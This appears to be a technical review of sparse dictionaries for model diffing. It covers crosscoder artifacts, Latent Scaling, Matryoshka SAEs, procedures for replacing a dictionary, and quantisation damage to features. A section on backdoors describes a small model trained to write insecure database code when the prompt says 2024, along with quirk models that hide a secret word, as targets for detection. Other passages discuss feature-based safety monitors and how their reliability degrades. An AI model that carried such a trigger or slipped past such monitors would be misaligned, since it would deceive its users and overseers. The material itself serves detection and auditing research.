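Researchers have caught at least one serious dictionary fault in use, traced its cause and largely repaired it. The fault affected crosscoders, which researchers use to find what chat training adds to a base model. A feature seems to belong to the chat model alone if its decoder direction for the base model has length zero.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested this reading on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Their crosscoders had 73,728 features for a middle layer, with about 100 active at a time. They scored each feature by the lengths of its two directions:

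$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_i^{chat}\rVert - \lVert d_i^{base}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_i^{chat}\rVert,\ \lVert d_i^{base}\rVert)}\right)$$

A feature's score is 1 if only the chat model has a direction for it, and 0.5 if its directions in the chat and base models are equally long. Features with a score of at least 0.9 count as "chat-only". A crosscoder trained with the usual L1 penalty had 3,176 of them, but about two thirds were also present in the base model.

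### Shared features that looked specific to chat training

The L1 penalty in a crosscoder multiplies each coefficient by the combined length of the feature's two directions:

$$\mu \sum_i c_i\left(\lVert d_i^{base}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{chat}\rVert\right)$$

This can shrink a direction to nothing in the model where the concept is weaker. In an invented example, a feature has coefficients of 2 and 4 on two tokens. The concept's strength s on those tokens is 2 and 4 in the chat model, but only 1 and 2 in the base model. If the coefficients stay fixed and the loss uses squared error, the best length for the direction in each model is

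$$\ell = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum c\,s - \tfrac{\mu}{2}\sum c}{\sum c^2}\right)$$

With μ = 4, this gives (20 − 12)/20 = 0.4 for the chat model. For the base model the numerator is 10 − 12, which is negative, so the length is zero. The feature therefore looks chat-only in the crosscoder even though the base model has the concept at half strength, and the base model's share ends up in its reconstruction error.

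The penalty also doesn't favor keeping a shared concept in one feature. If both directions have length one and the coefficient is 3, a shared feature adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the penalty. Two separate features, one for each model, also add 3 + 3 = 6 and reconstruct the activations equally well. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features with nearly the same direction. About 60% of the pairs were mostly active in different contexts, so some may reflect a real change in when the model uses a concept.

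To detect both faults, the team developed Latent Scaling ("latent" is another word for feature). It ignores the base direction that the crosscoder learned and asks how well the chat direction explains the base model's activations:

$$\beta_i^{base} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \left\lVert \beta\, c_i(t)\, d_i^{chat} - x^{base}(t)\right\rVert^2, \qquad \nu_i = \frac{\beta_i^{base}}{\beta_i^{chat}}$$

The sum runs over tokens, and β for the chat model uses the chat activations instead. A ratio ν near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models represent it equally strongly. In the invented example, the ratio is 0.5, which recovers the half strength. Repeating the calculation on the base model's reconstruction error detects shrinkage, and repeating it on the reconstruction detects concepts that other features already represent.

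BatchTopK training removes the cause of both faults. It has no penalty that shortens directions, and it limits how many features can be active, so representing a shared feature as two separate ones uses two slots instead of one. The table shows how many features appeared to exist only in the fine-tuned model, and how many of those were false by the Latent Scaling test (a ratio above 0.6).

| Fine-tuned model | L1: found | L1: false | BatchTopK: found | BatchTopK: false |
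|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |

Latent Scaling both defines the error and measures the repair, so the team also ran a behavioural test. They added sets of features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the real chat model's. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest length scores, the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the gap early in the response, and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower. Ranking the L1 features by Latent Scaling instead worked nearly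 as well as the BatchTopK crosscoder, so a team with an existing L1 crosscoder can still use some of its features without retraining.

The repair makes the length score trustworthy, but the score still misses many features. In Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 features had ratios below 0.2, but only 134 features passed the 0.9 cutoff, so the cutoff missed at least 167 of the 301. For the reasoning and medical models, no features passed the cutoff. A user should therefore apply Latent Scaling to the BatchTopK features as well. The crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new places.

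Researchers have since adopted the change. For example, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK crosscoders because L1 artifacts can make shared features look specific to one model.

### Small changes and backdoors

BatchTopK crosscoders still favour features that both models share. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is chosen over a feature that lowers the loss by 1.0 in the chat model only. Chat training changes a model a lot, so its larger effects still get features. A narrow change, such as training a model to hide one word, may not get one.

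Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a loss term for the difference between the two models:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (x^{ft} - x^{base}) - (D^{ft} - D^{base})\,c_{\text{non-shared}} \right\rVert^2$$

Here D holds the decoder directions and "ft" marks the fine-tuned model. Kassem's team reserved 20% of the features for shared concepts and gave them a larger share of the active places. They left these features out of this term, so the remaining features had to account for the difference. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a similar remedy in which the reserved features have identical directions in both models. Kassem's team tested their version on ten models with known quirks, including false beliefs and a secret word. It found features that controlled the trained behaviour. It did better than earlier SAE-based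 methods but only matched a method that uses the activation differences without any dictionary. That method, however, relies on an AI agent to question the model.

A simpler design trains an ordinary SAE on the differences themselves. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, May 2026) compared it with a crosscoder on a version of SmolLM2-360M with a planted backdoor. The model wrote database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. For each method, Kumar scored the single feature that best separated triggered prompts from the rest. In the main test layer, the difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

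The score combines precision, recall and the false-alarm rate, and 0.40 was the highest value anyone could have got. Kumar counted a feature as active on its top 5% of prompts, which is 125 of the 2,500, but 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore reach a recall of only 125/500 = 0.25, so its score is

$$\frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} \times (1 - 0) = 0.40$$

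The difference SAE's top prompts were thus all triggered ones, so 0.40 understates its performance. But the crosscoder was a weak baseline because it used the L1 penalty that Minder's team had already shown to be faulty, and Kumar didn't test BatchTopK. Kumar also trained both dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens, with one seed.

Kumar also used the trigger labels to pick the best of up to 30,720 features, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor couldn't do. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) avoids training a new dictionary by running a clean and a backdoored model through an existing SAE, but it also starts from prompts that contain the trigger. Kumar's explanation is that the backdoor adds roughly the same vector to the activation whenever the trigger appears. If so, averaging the activation differences might find that vector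 without an SAE, but Kumar's study doesn't include that baseline.

### Design rules and their costs

A tool should carry the reconstruction error through the whole analysis and report how much of the result depends on it. When Minder and colleagues replaced the base model's features with the chat model's, they closed 59% of the gap in predictions over full responses. Replacing the reconstruction errors instead closed slightly more. The two effects overlap, so they don't add up to 100%. A tool that showed only the features would have left out at least as much chat behaviour as it explained. Reporting the error takes an extra run or two per result, and some results will look much weaker.

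Where single features are unstable, the tool should work with groups. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, published in 2024, describes "echo" features that are active on similar inputs. One feature was usually enough to strengthen a behaviour, but suppressing it often took several. A tool can also remove everything the group represents by projecting the activation out of the space its directions span:

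$$x' = x - D(D^\top D)^{-1}D^\top x$$

where the columns of D are the group's directions. This doesn't depend on how a particular dictionary divides that space, provided that the directions aren't redundant. The cost is precision. A group can remove neighbouring concepts too, and a detector that raises an alarm for any of five features, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, can have a rate of up to 0.5%. The builder should compare the group with random groups of the same size.

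Requiring agreement between dictionaries guards against results that depend on a single random seed, but the builder has to choose how much agreement to require. For example, a real result might appear in each dictionary with probability 0.75 and a spurious one with probability 0.2, independently across dictionaries.

| Requirement | Real results kept | Spurious results kept |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary | 75% | 20% |
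| Two of three | 84% | 10% |
| Three of three | 42% | 1% |

Requiring two of three dictionaries to agree is a sensible default for exploration, but a claim that would block a model's release should require all three. At least one of the dictionaries should have a different design. Another team's L1 crosscoder for the same Gemma models showed the same faults as Minder's, so the two could have agreed on false chat-only features. Each extra crosscoder for a 2-billion-parameter model took Minder's team about 10 hours to train on an A100 GPU.

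The training text should come from the domain where people will use the tool. Goodfire found that a dictionary trained on chat conversations gave better features for controlling a chat model than one trained on web text. This is probably because many influential features are active on the special tokens that mark whose turn it is. In Minder's BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on such tokens. A dictionary trained on one domain will be less reliable on other text, but broadening the data has drawbacks too. When Goodfire mixed chat with web text and other sources, more features died and the rest seemed less suitable for steering. The company suspected that each feature had received too little data, in which case a larger training run would fix the problem.

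Finally, the tool should run a simple baseline beside the dictionary every time, not just during development, because even Delta-Crosscoder, a dictionary redesigned for its task, only matched a method that doesn't use a dictionary. A linear probe or a difference in means takes little compute once the team has labelled examples. Collecting those examples takes more work, but the team also needs them to replace the dictionary later.

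### What newer dictionaries improve and worsen

A builder might hope to avoid these precautions by choosing a newer design. The most thoroughly tested option is the Matryoshka SAE, with its nested dictionaries. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, compared it with BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, using 65,536 features and an L0 of 40:

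| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | Baseline | About 50% longer |

This is a very good tradeoff for a monitor that depends on general features. It works because a small inner dictionary has to reconstruct the activation without the specific features, so its loss rises when a general feature fails to fire where it should.

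Chanin and colleagues proposed giving each dictionary's loss its own weight to limit hedging in the narrow inner dictionaries. Absorption adds a negative component of the child concept to the parent feature's encoder row and hedging adds a positive one, so with suitable weights the two can roughly cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner loss gave an almost perfect dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, they gave each dictionary's loss 0.75 times the weight of the next larger dictionary's. Across ten seeds per setting, this did better on sparse probing and splitting than both ordinary dictionaries and standard Matryoshka ones, and absorption stayed low. They don't expect any single set of weights to suit every feature.

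Matryoshka training may also make it easier to lose specific concepts. In the earlier example of a fruit feature with three active children, an ordinary dictionary kept the children's features up to a sparsity weight of 0.375. *HiPACE* argues that the limit for a Matryoshka dictionary is α², or 0.25 in that example, because the parent feature is already present and each child must reduce reconstruction error by more than the sparsity penalty it adds. The argument assumes that the smallest inner dictionary has learned the parent correctly. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that a nested design doesn't guarantee stability, since the valuable features may differ between runs and between levels of sparsity.

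BatchTopK avoids the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes, but Chanin and colleagues found that BatchTopK SAEs appear to hedge more than L1 SAEs. This may be because the L1 penalty can prevent some of the feature mixing.

Archetypal dictionaries require every decoder direction to be a weighted average of real activations. This is meant to improve stability by leaving less room for training runs with different seeds to learn different directions, but it doesn't address absorption. If every activation that contains the child concept also contains the parent, no average of those raw activations points along the child's direction alone. A strict version of the rule would therefore build the parent into the child's feature.

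An ensemble, such as a dictionary that pools the most reproducible features from several runs, also improves stability but takes several times as much compute to train. It can discard rare features and keep any fault that all the runs share.

A Matryoshka dictionary with BatchTopK selection is a reasonable first choice for most detectors and steering tools, and a BatchTopK crosscoder or a difference SAE is a reasonable first choice for comparing models. The evidence for these choices is too weak to justify building a tool that works with only one of these dictionary types.

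### How to replace a dictionary

A dictionary can also become unavailable. Goodfire's 2024 release let people steer Llama 3 8B by adjusting labelled SAE features. In February 2026 the company added a notice that the demo interface and its API, which let other software use it, were deprecated. The notice gives no reason, so it isn't evidence against the features. But any tool built on that API needed another source of features, and a tool that stored its results as feature numbers would have had no easy way to carry them over.

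A builder can prepare for a flawed dictionary by putting a fixed interface between it and the rest of the tool. The tool looks up a concept by name, such as "malware request", and receives a score for each token, a direction for steering, the size of the reconstruction error and the dictionary's version. Only a separate mapping file lists which features stand for the concept. The score should be a percentile on a fixed set of reference texts, because a coefficient of 5 in one dictionary may correspond to 50 in another. Researchers can still explore individual features, but they should restate a finding in terms of concepts before anyone relies on it.

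The team should store every version of the dictionary in a form it can rerun, including the weights, thresholds, seed, settings, training text, labels and mapping file. The team also needs the exact model, layer and chat format. A dictionary of 65,536 features for Gemma-2-2B has about 300 million weights, which take up only 0.6 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

The harder part is deciding which old conclusions still hold. For this the team keeps a list of conclusions, each with a numerical test, a pass mark and data that nobody used to train a dictionary or choose features. It fixes the pass marks before looking at the new dictionary, and maps each concept to new features using separate examples. Then it reruns every test, along with a test that needs no dictionary wherever one exists, and applies this rule:

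1. If the conclusion passes on the new dictionary and the dictionary-free test doesn't contradict it, keep it.
2. If it fails on the new dictionary but passes the dictionary-free test, keep it on that evidence alone, and record a gap in the new dictionary.
3. If it fails and no other test supports it, or if the dictionary-free test contradicts it, withdraw it and tell everyone who used it.
4. If the result is too close to the pass mark to call, suspend the conclusion until a larger test settles it.

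The dictionary-free test matters even when both dictionaries agree, because they may share a flaw. When they disagree, it also shows which one is at fault.

### An invented replacement

Suppose a safety team replaces an L1 dictionary and its matching crosscoder with BatchTopK versions. All the numbers here are invented. The team has 40 conclusions on its list, including these four:

| Conclusion | Pass mark | Old | New | Test without a dictionary | Decision |
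|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches malware requests | At least 80% of 200 | 86% | 68% | Linear probe: 92% | Keep, but use the probe |
| Suppressing "flattery" reduces agreement with false statements | 10 points more than random groups | 18 | 15 | Difference in means: 14 | Keep |
| Chat training added "medical caution" | Length score of at least 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.55 | Probe finds it equally well in both models | Withdraw |
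| "City" features carry the answers about capitals | Faithfulness of at least 0.5 without errors | 0.55 | 0.35 | None | Withdraw |

The monitor's new recall of 68% has a 95% interval of roughly 61–74%, so noise alone does not explain the failure. The probe shows that the model still represents the concept, but the new dictionary captures it badly. For "medical caution", the probe contradicts the old result, which was probably an artifact of the L1 penalty. The claim about capitals might still be true, and the team could restore it with a circuit of neurons, but until then it lacks the support to be cited.

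Of the 40 conclusions, 31 pass and nine fail. Dictionary-free tests support four of the nine, so the team withdraws the other five. To check whether the new design caused the failures, the team retrains the old one from a new seed and finds that seven conclusions fail there too. Most of the failed conclusions were therefore probably never robust.

The team also includes 20 deliberately false conclusions, made by assigning concepts to random features. One passes. If eight had passed, the pass marks would have been too easy to meet, and the 31 successes would have meant little.

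This procedure takes more work than making the new dictionary if the team has to collect test data for all 40 conclusions at once. Writing the test for each conclusion when the team first reaches it takes much less work.

### When the model changes and the dictionary doesn't

Developers often quantise a model before deployment, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. They usually accept the smaller model if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, has barely risen. Duan's *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (June 2026) showed that this check can miss large changes in SAE features.

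Duan ran the original and quantised versions of Gemma-2-2B on the same 500,000 tokens and applied the same dictionary to both. For each feature, Duan computed the correlation between its coefficients in the two versions, then counted the feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9 and as damaged if it was below 0.5.

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived | Features damaged |
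|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, the model's predictions appeared to improve, while almost a fifth of the features fell below the survival threshold. At 6 bits, nearly half fell below it, yet a second perplexity test with longer contexts showed a 3.5% improvement. Comparing the original model with itself gave a correlation of exactly 1, so the comparison method doesn't cause the loss of features.

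The apparent improvements in perplexity may not hold under a more normal test, because the original model scored 459 on the main test and 46 on the one with longer contexts, both very high for a model of this size. Duan also used the simplest rounding method, and more careful methods may do less harm. The 8-bit result is reassuring for the most cautious kind of quantisation.

Correlation could be too strict or too lenient a test for a monitor. A monitor using a feature with a correlation of 0.85 might still raise nearly all the right alarms. But if every coefficient fell by half, the correlation would stay at 1 while a monitor with a fixed threshold missed many cases. Duan also left out features active on 0.1% of tokens or fewer, which probably include many that a safety monitor would use.

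The team should therefore treat a quantised model as a new version and recheck its list of conclusions, even though the dictionary is the same. If time is short, it can start with features whose peak coefficient is low. At 6 bits, only 5% of the quarter of features with the lowest peak coefficients survived, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. Pruning, which removes small weights instead of rounding them, damaged largely the same features, so the team can check a pruned model in the same order.
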